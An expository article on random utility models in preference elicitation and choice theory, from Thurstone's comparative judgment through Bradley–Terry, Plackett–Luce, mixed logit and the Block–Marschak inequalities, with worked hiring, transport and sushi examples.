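# Random utility models for eliciting non-deterministic preferences of individuals and groups

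## Deterministic and random preferences

A random utility model is a mathematical description of a person whose answer to the same question can differ from one time to the next. The person assigns each option a number, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest number, but part of every number is random. Psychologists built the first such models in the 1920s to study how people judge weights and handwriting. Economists later used them to predict what people buy and how they travel. Computer scientists now use them to decide which questions to ask when a decision depends on what people want.

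Hiring shows why the choice of questions matters. In *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) describe a group that must choose from a large field of candidates, who differ in experience, technical skill and communication skill. In principle, every member could rank all the candidates, but 100 candidates make 4,950 pairs. A member can infer many of the comparisons from others (if Ana beats Ben and Ben beats Chloe, then Ana beats Chloe). Even so, a perfectly planned series of comparisons may take 525 questions, because 100 candidates can be ranked in 100! ways and a yes-or-no answer cannot be relied on to rule out more than half of the rankings still possible. That is too many questions for a busy committee. Zhao and colleagues propose that a computer system ask other employees a limited number of questions and estimate the hiring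 group's preferences from their answers.

The *alternatives* are the options a person or group is choosing among. A *ranking* orders them from best to worst, and a *utility function* gives each one a number, with higher numbers for better alternatives. *Preference elicitation* means asking people questions to learn enough about their preferences to make a decision. This usually requires far less than their full preferences. A committee filling one job, for example, doesn't need to rank every applicant. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013), in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, call the difficulty of getting full reports the "preference bottleneck". Their examples are airline bookings, with their huge number of possible itineraries, and votes on several linked issues at once. They distinguish elicitation for *personalised choice*, which means predicting or recommending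 what one person prefers, from elicitation for *social choice*, which means choosing one alternative or ranking for a whole group.

### One fixed ranking, or a new one each time

In a deterministic preference model, a person has one fixed ranking or utility function and always answers according to it. This makes every answer very informative. Three candidates allow six rankings, and the single answer "Ana over Ben" rules out three of them. Only the order of the utilities affects the answers, not their size. Someone with utilities of 2, 1.5 and 0.2 for Ana, Ben and Chloe gives the same answers as someone with utilities of 200, 3 and 1.

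If a member prefers Ana to Ben on Monday and Ben to Ana on Thursday, no single ranking fits both answers. The analyst then has to discard one answer or use a different model.

A random utility model allows for both. It writes the utility of alternative $j$ as

$$U_j = \theta_j + \varepsilon_j$$

where $\theta_j$ is the mean utility, the fixed part, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the noise, the random part. The person draws a value of the noise for every alternative, adds it to the mean utility, and chooses the alternative with the highest total. So the person picks $j$ whenever, for every other alternative $k$,

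$$\varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_j < \theta_j - \theta_k.$$

This condition depends only on differences in utility, so a committee member who adds one point to every candidate does not change the ranking.

Suppose a random utility model gives Ana, Ben and Chloe mean utilities of 2, 1.5 and 0.2, and a separate coin toss for each candidate adds or subtracts 1. Of the eight equally likely draws, Ana comes first in five, Ben in two and Chloe in one, so their choice probabilities are 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. If Ana's mean utility rises to 4, she comes first in all eight draws. A deterministic model would predict the same answers in both cases, because the order of the means hasn't changed. Under a random utility model, the frequency of people's answers therefore provides information about how far apart the alternatives are, as well as which is ahead.

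Each draw assigns one number to each alternative, and ordering the alternatives by these numbers gives a consistent ranking. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) contrasts this with an older model from Condorcet, the eighteenth-century theorist of voting. Condorcet supposed that there is a true ranking and that a voter gets each pair right with the same probability $p$, independently of the other pairs. Such a voter can prefer Ana to Ben, Ben to Chloe and Chloe to Ana. With three alternatives, a cycle like this occurs with probability $p(1-p)$, or about 19% of the time when $p$ is 0.75.

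Answers are guaranteed to be consistent only within a single draw. In the coin-toss example, each candidate beats the next one down with probability 0.75. If the committee member answers all three questions from one draw, the answers cannot form a circle. If the member draws afresh before each question, they form a circle about 19% of the time, just as in Condorcet's model. An analyst who applies a random utility model to a questionnaire therefore has to decide which answers come from the same draw.

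The deterministic model is the special case of a random model in which the noise is zero. *Choice, preference, and utility* (2016), a survey chapter in a handbook of mathematical psychology, treats it as the case in which a single preference has all the probability.

### Where the randomness comes from

Strzalecki (2025) points out in *Random Utility* that people's observed choices look random in both laboratory studies of perception and economic experiments. The formula above is compatible with at least four possible explanations for this.

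One explanation for random preferences is that a person's judgments really do vary. The psychologist Louis Thurstone started from this idea in his 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. An observer who compares the same two weights or handwriting specimens many times does not always give the same verdict, and Thurstone concluded that the impression an object makes on the observer "is not fixed. It fluctuates." The impressions made by more ambiguous objects fluctuate more widely.

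A person may also have a stable preference but fail to express it because of haste, a misread question or a slip of the hand. The handbook chapter distinguishes this case, in which preferences are fixed and responses are random, from the first, in which preferences are random and responses follow them without error.

Differences between people can also make answers random. If 60 members of a staff of 100 have always preferred Ana and 40 have always preferred Ben, an analyst who asks one randomly chosen member which of the two they prefer will hear "Ana" with probability 0.6. Nobody on the staff changes their mind or answers carelessly, so the randomness comes entirely from the analyst's choice of whom to ask.

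Finally, the analyst may lack relevant facts. Perhaps those 60 people all work in a department that needs Ana's skills. An analyst who knew each person's department could predict every answer, but otherwise the answers look like noise. Better data reduce this kind of noise, but not the noise caused by slips of the hand.

If each person answers only once, the answers cannot show whether each person's preferences vary from choice to choice or whether different people have different but fixed preferences. In Thurstone's model, one person draws a new utility function for each choice and then maximises it. McFadden (1976) observed in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that this is "formally equivalent" to a model in which the experimenter draws people at random from a population with differing but fixed utility functions and offers each of them a single choice. This equivalence let economists use Thurstone's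 mathematics while still assuming that each consumer has stable preferences.

In each of four imaginary staffs, 60% of people say "Ana" when asked to choose between Ana and Ben. The last column shows the share who would repeat their answer if the analyst asked again, assuming that fluctuations and slips on the two occasions are independent.

| What the staff are like | Say "Ana" the first time | Give the same answer twice |
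|---|---|---|
| Everyone fluctuates, and favours Ana on 60% of occasions | 60% | 52% |
| Everyone prefers Ana, but 40% of answers are slips | 60% | 52% |
| 60% always prefer Ana, 40% always prefer Ben, no slips | 60% | 100% |
| 80% prefer Ana, 20% prefer Ben, a third of answers are slips | 60% | 56% |

An analyst cannot tell these staffs apart from a single round of answers, however many people take part. A second round separates stable disagreement from everything else, but neither it nor any number of further rounds can separate the first two rows. Because taste cannot be measured directly, the analyst needs some other kind of evidence to tell a changing preference from a badly reported one, such as whether people disown their earlier answers when they see them again.

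Thurstone saw part of this difficulty. His law first applied to one observer who judges each pair many times, which he called Case I. Case II extended it to a group in which each person judges each pair once. He noted that this also requires assuming that impressions across the group follow the same bell-shaped distribution he had used to define the scale for one observer. He thought this assumption safe if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about the things being judged.

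A year later, Thurstone tested the idea on a group divided in these ways. For *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he asked 239 Chicago undergraduates which of two nationalities or races they would rather associate with, for all 210 pairs from a list of 21. He deliberately left the group mixed in religion and family origin. One scale value for each nationality was enough to reproduce the observed percentages with an average error of about three points. The largest error, six points, was for Jews, who made up 15% of the students. Thurstone noted that prejudice against them was common among the rest. He suspected that opinion of Jews might have two peaks, in which case the variation around the average was a disagreement between two groups rather than noise.

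The students also answered 21 of the pairs twice, with the repeats scattered through the form to make it hard to recall their first answers. The group's percentages moved by only about two points on average. This suggests that the percentages are stable, but it doesn't show how many students changed their answers. In the table above, the four rows differ in how many staff switch, yet the share who say "Ana" stays at about 60% in the second round, even where nearly half do.

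A transport planner who wants to know what share of commuters will take the bus can use the choice probabilities without knowing what makes the answers vary. The cause matters a great deal once somebody has to act on the answers. In the second row, all the staff prefer Ana, so the 40% who said "Ben" would want the analyst to overrule their answer. In the third row, that 40% really do prefer Ben, so hiring Ana disappoints them, and a third candidate whom everyone finds acceptable might be the better choice for the group.

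The same question arises when making a choice for each person separately. In the third row, the analyst should believe each person's answer, because it is always right. In the fourth row, each answer is right only two times in three, and recommending Ana to everybody would suit 80% of them. Even for a person who said "Ben", the odds are two to one that they prefer Ana. So with the same data, an analyst could reasonably follow each person's answer or set it aside, depending on where the analyst thinks the noise comes from.

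The 2012 paper on social choice by Azari Soufiani and colleagues follows Condorcet's tradition of treating each voter's ranking as a noisy report about a true state of the world, which the group is trying to estimate. This is natural when a panel judges which bridge design is strongest, but much less natural when a family chooses a holiday, where rankings may differ simply because people have different tastes.

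### A short history

In 1927, Thurstone proposed a scale that measures the distance between two items by how often observers confuse them. Two specimens of handwriting are far apart on the scale if observers nearly always agree on which is better, and close together if their verdicts split almost evenly. This let psychologists measure qualities that no physical instrument can, such as excellence or the appeal of an opinion.

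In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule for choice probabilities that made no reference to hidden utilities. Under this rule, the odds between two alternatives should stay the same when other alternatives are added to the set. From that rule alone he derived a formula for choices from sets of any size.

H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak connected the two approaches in 1960. They proved that each version of Luce's formula follows from some random utility model. They also asked, more generally, whether a given table of choice probabilities could have come from a distribution over rankings. For example, no such distribution exists if 80% of a population choose Ana over Ben, 80% Ben over Chloe and 80% Chloe over Ana. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of those three preferences, so the three shares can add up to at most 200%, and here they add up to 240%. Block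 and Marschak found the full conditions under which a distribution exists for three or four alternatives, and McFadden and Marcel Richter later extended them to any number.

McFadden's 1974 work made the theory a practical tool for economists by tying mean utility to things an analyst can measure, such as the cost of each option. He later described the attributes of the alternatives, in Access Magazine, as setting a "tipping point in the distribution of tastes" at which people switch from one option to another. An analyst can then predict how a fare change will affect the share of people who take the bus.

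The statistician Robin Plackett moved from single choices to whole rankings in *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975). He defined a probability distribution over all possible orders of a set of objects and applied it to election votes. Most later work on rankings starts from this model, now called the Plackett–Luce model, largely because its probabilities are easy to compute.

That convenience requires assuming one particular shape for the noise. In 2012 Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia gave a method for estimating models with many other noise shapes, including the bell curve Thurstone used. In 2013 they added measured attributes of both people and alternatives, and used the resulting model to decide whom to ask next. Zhao and colleagues remark that most earlier elicitation methods assumed deterministic preferences. These include methods that choose questions by minimax regret, a rule that guards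 against the largest possible loss.

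## From utility and noise to choice probabilities

Once an analyst has specified the mean utilities and the distribution of the noise, a random utility model gives the probability of every possible answer. With two alternatives, a person prefers A to B, written $A \succ B$, when $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < \theta_A - \theta_B$, and therefore

$$P(A \succ B) = F(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that the difference between the two noise terms is less than $x$.

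The simplest assumption is that the noise is independent and identically distributed across alternatives, which makes $F$ the same function for every pair. $F$ rises from 0 to 1 as A's lead grows, and it equals one half when the mean utilities are equal.

### Normal and Gumbel noise

Thurstone used normal noise, which follows the bell curve. If each noise term has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between two of them is also normal, with variance $2\sigma^2$. This gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model:

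$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta_A - \theta_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $x$. The model's second name comes from the statistician Frederick Mosteller, who developed it in 1951. Thurstone had listed it as Case V, the simplest version of his law, and recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling". An analyst can also use the formula to calculate a difference in utility from a choice probability. If a committee member prefers Ana to Ben two times in three, a table of the normal distribution gives 0.43, and multiplying by $\sqrt{2}$ puts Ana 0.61 standard deviations of noise above Ben in utility.

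The other common choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the right. A standard Gumbel variable falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows the logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}} = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

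The log odds of preferring A to B are then $\theta_A - \theta_B$. The weight $\lambda_j = e^{\theta_j}$ is often easier to work with, because each alternative's probability of being preferred is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe (A, B and C in the formulas) have mean utilities of 1.386, 0.693 and 0, so their weights are 4, 2 and 1. A committee member prefers Ana to Ben with probability 4/6, or 2/3. The probability is 4/5 for preferring Ana to Chloe and 2/3 for preferring Ben to Chloe.

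Normal noise would lead to almost the same predictions. Suppose an analyst has seen only that Ana beats Ben two times in three and that Ben beats Chloe two times in three. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so Ana should beat Chloe by 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model the distances add, and the prediction is 80.5%. Telling these two figures apart would take around 20,000 answers. *Binary Choice* cites the economist Kenneth Train's view that the choice between the two kinds of noise is "generally inconsequential".

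The predictions do diverge for lopsided pairs. In a longer list where each candidate beats the one just below it two-thirds of the time, a candidate should beat the one seven places above it in one comparison in 129 under Bradley–Terry, but only about one in 780 under Thurstone–Mosteller. An analyst who cares about rare upsets therefore has to pay attention to the shape of the noise distribution.

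### From pairs to full rankings

With normal noise, finding the probability that a given candidate comes first among ten generally requires numerical integration. With Gumbel noise, this probability has a simple formula for any number of candidates.

A change of variable shows why the Gumbel case is easier. If we replace each utility $U_j$ with $T_j = e^{-U_j}$, the highest utility becomes the smallest $T$. With Gumbel noise, $T_j$ is distributed like the waiting time for an alarm that rings at random, $\lambda_j$ times an hour on average. Ranking the candidates by utility is then the same as listing them in the order their alarms first ring.

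Ana's alarm rings four times an hour on average, Ben's twice and Chloe's once. Of every seven rings, four are Ana's, so she comes first with probability 4/7. An alarm of this kind has no memory: however long Ben and Chloe have already waited, their chances of ringing next are the same as at the start. Ben therefore comes second with probability 2/3, given that Ana was first. The probability of the ranking Ana, Ben, Chloe is

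$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{4}{4+2+1} \times \frac{2}{2+1} = \frac{8}{21} \approx 38\%.$$

The same argument works for any number of alternatives. If $\pi(r)$ is the alternative in place $r$ of a ranking of $m$ alternatives, the Plackett–Luce model gives the ranking the probability

$$P(\pi) = \prod_{r=1}^{m} \frac{\lambda_{\pi(r)}}{\lambda_{\pi(r)} + \lambda_{\pi(r+1)} + \dots + \lambda_{\pi(m)}}.$$

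A full ranking is thus equivalent to a series of choices: the favourite from the whole set, then the favourite from what remains, and so on. An analyst can combine pairwise answers, single choices and full rankings in one model because they all depend on the same weights. Koyejo's *Human Preference Models* describes Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce as the main models used in machine learning from human preferences.

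### Utility has no unit apart from the noise

Because only differences in utility matter, weights of 400, 200 and 100 give the same predictions as 4, 2 and 1. Analysts usually set one alternative's utility to zero, as with Chloe's here.

The unit of utility is just as arbitrary. If we double every mean utility and every noise term, all the totals double and their order stays the same. Ana beats Ben two times in three if her mean utility is 0.69 higher than his and the noise is standard Gumbel, or if it is 6.9 higher and the noise is ten times as large. Increasing the noise therefore has the same effect on choice probabilities as shrinking the differences in mean utility, so we can infer only the ratio of these differences to the noise from the answers.

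The formulas above conceal this because they fix the amount of noise in advance. According to TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a Gumbel variable with scale parameter $\mu$ has variance $\pi^2/6\mu^2$, so setting $\mu = 1$ fixes the variance at about 1.64. Any difference between the assumed and real noise then rescales the estimated utilities. Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, describe this as a hidden multiplier on every estimate, with the multiplier shrinking as the noise grows. They note that with independent, identically distributed noise, an analyst cannot recover the multiplier from a single source of data.

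This makes it hard to compare two people. Suppose Dina's answers fit weights of 4, 2 and 1, while Emil's fit weights of 16, 4 and 1. Emil prefers Ana to Ben 80% of the time and Ana to Chloe 94% of the time, and his fitted utilities are exactly double Dina's. He may care twice as much about who gets the job, or he may care as much as Dina but judge with half as much noise, perhaps because he read the applications more closely. He could even care less than she does, if his judgments are less than half as noisy as hers. A committee that added up its members' fitted utilities would give Emil's differences twice the weight of Dina's, which is hard to justify if he only read more carefully.

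The analyst can still compare ratios of utility differences, because the noise cancels out of them. For both Dina and Emil, Ben's utility is exactly halfway between Ana's and Chloe's. If Emil's weights were 16, 1 and 4, no change in the amount of noise could turn Dina's utilities into his, and the analyst could conclude that their tastes differ. Hensher and colleagues recommend testing whether two sets of answers differ only in their noise before interpreting the difference in any other way. If the analyst assumes that two data sets share the same underlying utilities, comparing them also shows how much noisier one is than the other.

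Researchers have disagreed about how much of the variation in people's estimated tastes this explains. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes the view that much of it is a pure scale effect, in which all of a person's attribute weights are larger or smaller together because that person chooses less or more randomly than others. Hess and Train (2017) object that this is only one form of correlation between tastes. A person with large weights on every attribute might choose unusually consistently or might care unusually strongly, and no model can separate the two, although many published papers claim to have done so.

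The confusion affects published results. *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* (Davis, Burton and Kragt, 2019) used data from two choice experiments to show that the reported parameters changed with the arbitrary decision of which quantity to fix. A researcher who interprets those parameters as measures of taste could therefore draw different conclusions from the same answers.

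### Red buses and blue buses

In keeping with Luce's rule, the Plackett–Luce model fixes the odds between Ana and Ben at 4 to 2 whoever else applies. In a two-way contest Ana wins with probability 2/3 and Ben with 1/3. When Chloe joins, the probabilities fall to 4/7 and 2/7, which are still in the ratio 2 to 1. Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, states this property as the first of Luce's axioms. For any set $S$ that contains both $x$ and $y$,

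$$\frac{P(x \text{ from } \{x,y\})}{P(y \text{ from } \{x,y\})} = \frac{P(x \text{ from } S)}{P(y \text{ from } S)}.$$

Its name is independence of irrelevant alternatives. (Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name in voting theory is a different requirement, which concerns how a group's ranking depends on its members' rankings.)

When the property holds, the analyst can reuse the committee's answers if Ana later withdraws, and predict without further questions that Ben will win with probability 2/3 and Chloe with probability 1/3. The property also lets an analyst learn about a large set of alternatives from questions about small subsets.

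A standard example from transport research shows how it can fail. In *Nested logit*, Bierlaire describes a traveller who can go by car or by bus. Both take the same time, and only time matters, so each has a probability of 1/2. Now suppose that half the buses are red and half are blue, and the analyst lists them as separate alternatives. All three alternatives have the same mean utility, so the model gives each a probability of 1/3, and the total for buses rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But the colour of a bus gives nobody a reason to switch from car to bus, so the sensible prediction is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each colour of bus.

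The same problem arises in hiring. If another candidate applies with nearly the same record as Ana and the same weight of 4, Ben's chance of coming first drops from 2/7 (29%) to 2/11 (18%). Yet almost everyone who would have picked Ben over Ana would presumably also pick him over the new candidate. With enough candidates like Ana, the model would put Ben's chance arbitrarily close to zero.

Replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise does not solve this, because any independent, identically distributed noise gives three equally good alternatives a probability of one third each, by symmetry. The problem is the independence assumption. Whatever makes a traveller favour the bus on a given morning, such as heavy traffic or a wish to read, raises the utility of both buses. But a model with independent noise draws separate noise for the red bus and the blue bus, which gives two separate chances for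 a bus to have higher utility than the car.

### Correlated noise and mixed tastes

Thurstone had allowed for correlated noise from the start. In the full version of his law, the variance of the difference between two impressions is $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2$, where $r$ is their correlation. He expected $r$ to be positive when a judge in a generous mood overrates both handwriting specimens, and negative when seeing one very fine specimen makes the other look worse. For most practical purposes he set $r$ to zero because the arithmetic was otherwise too laborious.

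Fifty years later, *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) proposed a workable way to estimate a model with correlated normal noise for choices among several alternatives. In the bus example, suppose the car and the two buses have equal mean utilities and equal variances, and the noise terms of the two buses have correlation $r$. The car's share rises from 33% when $r$ is 0 to 38% when it is 0.5, 45% when it is 0.9, and 50% when it is 1. When $r$ is 1, the two buses always have the same utility, so the traveller in effect compares the car with a single bus. Bierlaire's remedy, the nested logit model, keeps a simple formula by grouping similar alternatives into nests whose members share part of their noise.

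Mixed logit takes a different route and lets tastes vary. Suppose that the analyst describes each alternative $j$ by a list of measured attributes $x_j$, such as cost and travel time, and that a person's mean utility is $x_j \cdot \beta$, where $\beta$ lists the importance of each attribute to that person. "Logit" is the economists' name for the choice formula that Gumbel noise produces. Mixed logit averages that formula over the distribution $G$ of tastes in the population:

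$$P(j \text{ from } S) = \int \frac{e^{x_j \cdot \beta}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{x_k \cdot \beta}}\, dG(\beta)$$

Suppose half of all commuters choose the car over a bus with odds of 9 to 1, and the other half choose the bus with the same odds. With one kind of bus, the car's overall share is 50%. When a bus of a second colour is added, the car's share is 9/11 among the car lovers and 1/19 among the bus lovers, which averages to 44%. If the odds were 99 to 1, the car would keep 49%. The population violates independence of irrelevant alternatives even though every commuter obeys it, because most of the people who take the new bus were already taking the old one.

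Mixed logit can also model repeated choices by keeping a person's $\beta$ fixed across a whole questionnaire and drawing new Gumbel noise for each answer. In the population with 9-to-1 odds, a commuter who chooses twice between the car and one bus gives the same answer 82% of the time. If everyone were indifferent on average, the figure would be 50%, although the car's share on each occasion would be the same in both populations. According to Train, standard logit cannot represent this persistence over time, random variation in taste, or flexible patterns of substitution.

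McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model arbitrarily closely under mild conditions. They also noted that the theorem gives no practical guidance on which distribution of tastes to use or how many terms are needed for a good approximation. Their construction may require adding many variables built from the original attributes, such as squares and products.

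Common applications do not do this, which limits the choice behavior they can represent. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) shows that, for choices from different subsets of a fixed list of alternatives, full flexibility typically requires the number of attributes to be at least the number of alternatives minus one. Consider three candidates described only by years of experience: eight for Ana, five for Ben and two for Chloe. Suppose a candidate's mean utility to a committee member is a constant for that candidate plus the member's personal weight times experience. Ben's mean utility then differs from the average of Ana's and Chloe's by the same amount for every member. Therefore, no distribution of personal weights can closely reproduce a committee in which half the members always rank Ben first and the other half always rank him last.

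The paper applies the theorem to DVD sales data, using three products and the option of buying nothing, with two attributes for each. A linear mixed logit model could not closely approximate half of the 24 possible rankings. This can lead to bad decisions, as in the paper's hypothetical market where a retailer has to drop one of two products. A quarter of the customers will buy nothing if their favourite disappears, but the model may predict that they will switch to something else, causing the retailer to drop the wrong product.

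### Alternatives that divide opinion

The Thurstone–Mosteller and Plackett–Luce models also assume that people's utilities vary by the same amount for every alternative. A normal random utility model relaxes this by giving alternative $j$ its own standard deviation $\sigma_j$. With independent noise,

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta_A - \theta_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right).$$

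Equal choice probabilities no longer imply equal differences in utility. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three handwriting specimens whose impressions fluctuate by different amounts. Judges prefer the second specimen to the first 71% of the time and the third to the second equally often, but the second gap in utility is one and a half times as wide as the first. The percentages match because the better specimens are more ambiguous. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone later developed a way to estimate these separate amounts of variation and a criterion for deciding whether the data require them.

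Unequal variances can also produce patterns that the simpler models rule out. Suppose three dishes have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −1. The best and worst each have a standard deviation of 1, while the middle one divides opinion and has a standard deviation of 3. The best dish beats the middle one 62% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst 62% of the time. From those two figures, Bradley–Terry predicts that the best will beat the worst 73% of the time, but in this example it does so 92% of the time.

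In *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2018) looked for such patterns in rankings of the same ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 customers in Japan. They fitted a normal random utility model with 20 parameters, a mean and a variance for each kind. They fixed tuna's mean at 0 and its variance at 1 to set the scale's origin and unit.

The fitted model ranked fatty tuna first, with a 0.692 probability of beating ordinary tuna, which came second. Ordinary tuna had only a 0.554 probability of beating shrimp, which came third, and many neighbouring pairs in the middle of the ranking were close to even. Cucumber roll came last by a clear margin. Sea urchin had the largest variance and tuna roll the smallest, which fits their reputations, since people tend to find sea urchin either delicious or disgusting, while few have strong feelings about tuna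 roll.

Mao and colleagues compared this model with two simpler ones, Plackett–Luce and the Mallows model, by checking how well each reproduced the share of customers who ranked one kind of sushi above another, for every pair of kinds. The Mallows model has a reference ranking and a single probability $p$ instead of utilities, so it is not a random utility model. It orders each pair in agreement with the reference ranking with probability $p$, as in Condorcet's model, and starts again if the result contains a cycle.

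The Mallows model can closely resemble Plackett–Luce in a small example. Suppose the reference ranking is Ana, Ben, Chloe and $p$ is 2/3. All three pairs are in the reference order with probability 8/27, and a cycle occurs with probability 6/27. Discarding the cycles gives the reference ranking a probability of 8/21, the same as in the Plackett–Luce example. The two models assign different probabilities to only two of the six rankings.

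| Ranking | Plackett–Luce, weights 4, 2, 1 | Mallows, $p$ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| Ana, Chloe, Ben | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Ben, Ana, Chloe | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The similarity depends on the equal spacing of the three candidates. In the Mallows model, the probability for a pair depends only on how many places apart the two alternatives are in the reference ranking. All nine neighbouring pairs of sushi must therefore have the same probability, which cannot be right if fatty tuna is well ahead of the next kind and the kinds in the middle of the ranking are nearly tied. Plackett–Luce allows uneven gaps but cannot represent sea urchin's wide variance. On the sushi data, both models had large errors for some pairs, and the normal model fit the observed shares much more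 closely.

With 5,000 rankings and 20 parameters, overfitting is not a plausible explanation for this. But the extra parameters can be a disadvantage when data are scarce. Azari Soufiani and colleagues had earlier fitted the normal model and Plackett–Luce to small random samples of the sushi rankings and tested each on 100 other rankings. With samples of 50, the normal model predicted significantly better. With samples of 10, the results varied so much that neither model had a clear advantage.

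A wide variance also does not fully describe a dish that people either love or hate. The normal distribution has a single peak, so the fitted variance cannot distinguish a broad spread of opinions about sea urchin from a split into two camps, a possibility that Thurstone raised in his nationality study.

### The same model for errors of judgment

Mao and colleagues also fitted the model to rankings that don't depend on taste. The data came from *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting* (2013), for which Mao, Procaccia and Chen paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, ten cents per ranking. In one task, workers ranked four sliding-tile puzzles by how few moves it would take to solve them. Each puzzle was a three-by-three board with eight numbered tiles and a gap. In the other task, workers ranked four pictures, each with about 200 dots, from fewest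 dots to most.

Both tasks have a correct answer, and the experimenters could control how hard it was to find. The four puzzles in a set were spaced three moves apart, and the closest to completion needed 5, 7, 9 or 11 moves, depending on the level of difficulty. Neighbouring pictures differed by 9, 7, 5 or 3 dots. Each task had 40 sets at each of the four levels, with about 20 rankings per set, or about 3,200 rankings per task.

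The normal model again came closest to the observed pairwise shares, although the variances were more even than for sushi. Here, the probability of preferring one alternative to another is the probability of getting a comparison right. For the puzzles, this probability fell as the boards got further from the solution. Workers could tell a 7-move puzzle from a 10-move one more easily than a 13-move puzzle from a 16-move one. For the dots, accuracy was about the same for all neighbouring pairs at the easier levels, where neighbouring pictures differed by a similar percentage of their dots. When they differed by only three dots, workers identified the pictures with the fewest and the most dots more reliably than they ordered the ones in between.

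Like the dots ranking, the sushi ranking had clear extremes and an uncertain middle. The uncertainty for sushi reflects customers who want different things, whereas for the dots it reflects workers who cannot see a small difference. The fitted means and variances do not distinguish these cases, and the analyst can tell them apart only because dots can be counted.

The puzzle task has a correct answer, but workers put different amounts of effort into finding it. Most compared the puzzles in their heads, some used pencil and paper, some built a physical puzzle and slid the pieces around, and a few wrote programs that found the exact number of moves. Part of the noise in the puzzle rankings therefore comes from these differences in effort, rather than from mistakes that everyone is equally likely to make. Workers who compared dots did not report such varied methods, and several said they could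 not think of any way to do better.

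## Do people's choices fit a random utility model?

If the Plackett–Luce model fits someone's answers badly, the noise may have a different distribution from the one the model assumes. To test random utility itself, an analyst has to drop every assumption about the noise, including independence across alternatives, and require only that the distribution of utilities not depend on which alternatives are on offer. Each draw of utilities ranks the alternatives (leaving ties aside), so this general model assigns a probability to each possible ranking. The person draws a ranking and picks the highest-ranked available alternative.

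### What random utility rules out

Suppose 60% of a staff choose Ana over Ben, and then Chloe applies. In a random utility model, Ana's share may fall, because some of her supporters may prefer Chloe, but it cannot rise. Everyone who picks Ana from all three ranks her above Ben, and so also picked her from the pair. Economists call this condition regularity: adding an alternative to a set cannot raise the choice probability of any alternative already in it. Regularity is much weaker than independence of irrelevant alternatives. The example of the red and blue buses violates independence but not regularity, since the second bus only takes riders away from the other options.

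The size of the fall is informative too. With the earlier Plackett–Luce weights of 4, 2 and 1, Ana beats Ben 66.7% of the time and wins the three-way choice 57.1% of the time. The missing 9.5% must come from draws in which Chloe beats Ana and Ana beats Ben, so it is exactly the probability of the ranking Chloe, Ana, Ben. A similar calculation gives the probability that Ana comes last:

$$1 - P(A \text{ from } AB) - P(A \text{ from } AC) + P(A \text{ from } ABC) = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{4}{5} + \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 10.5\%.$$

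The formula subtracts the draws in which Ana beats Ben and the draws in which she beats Chloe. It then adds back the draws in which she beats both, because it has subtracted those twice.

Block and Marschak extended this calculation to any number of alternatives. For an alternative $x$ in a set $S$, they add up the choice probabilities of $x$ from every set $T$ that contains $S$, with alternating signs:

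$$q(x,S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, P(x \text{ from } T)$$

Here $|T|$ is the number of alternatives in $T$. If a random utility model produced the choices, $q(x,S)$ is the probability that $x$ ranks below everything outside $S$ and above everything else in $S$. Probabilities can't be negative, so each sum must be at least zero. These conditions are called the Block–Marschak inequalities. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that they are sufficient as well as necessary, so if they all hold, some distribution over rankings reproduces all the choice probabilities.

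With three alternatives, regularity is enough to ensure that choices fit a random utility model. The probability that Ana ranks last equals the drop in Ben's share when Chloe is added to a choice between Ana and Ben, plus the drop in Chloe's share when Ben is added to a choice between Ana and Chloe. Under regularity neither drop can be negative, so the probability can't be negative either.

With four alternatives, the inequalities require more than regularity. Suppose Ana gets 50% against Ben, adding either Chloe or David lowers her share to 30%, and adding both lowers it to 5%. Her share never rises when a candidate is added, so regularity holds. But Chloe and David each take 20 points from Ana on their own, so together they can take at most 40, which would leave her with at least 10%. The Block–Marschak sum is 50 − 30 − 30 + 5 = −5%, and because it is negative, no distribution over rankings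 can produce these figures.

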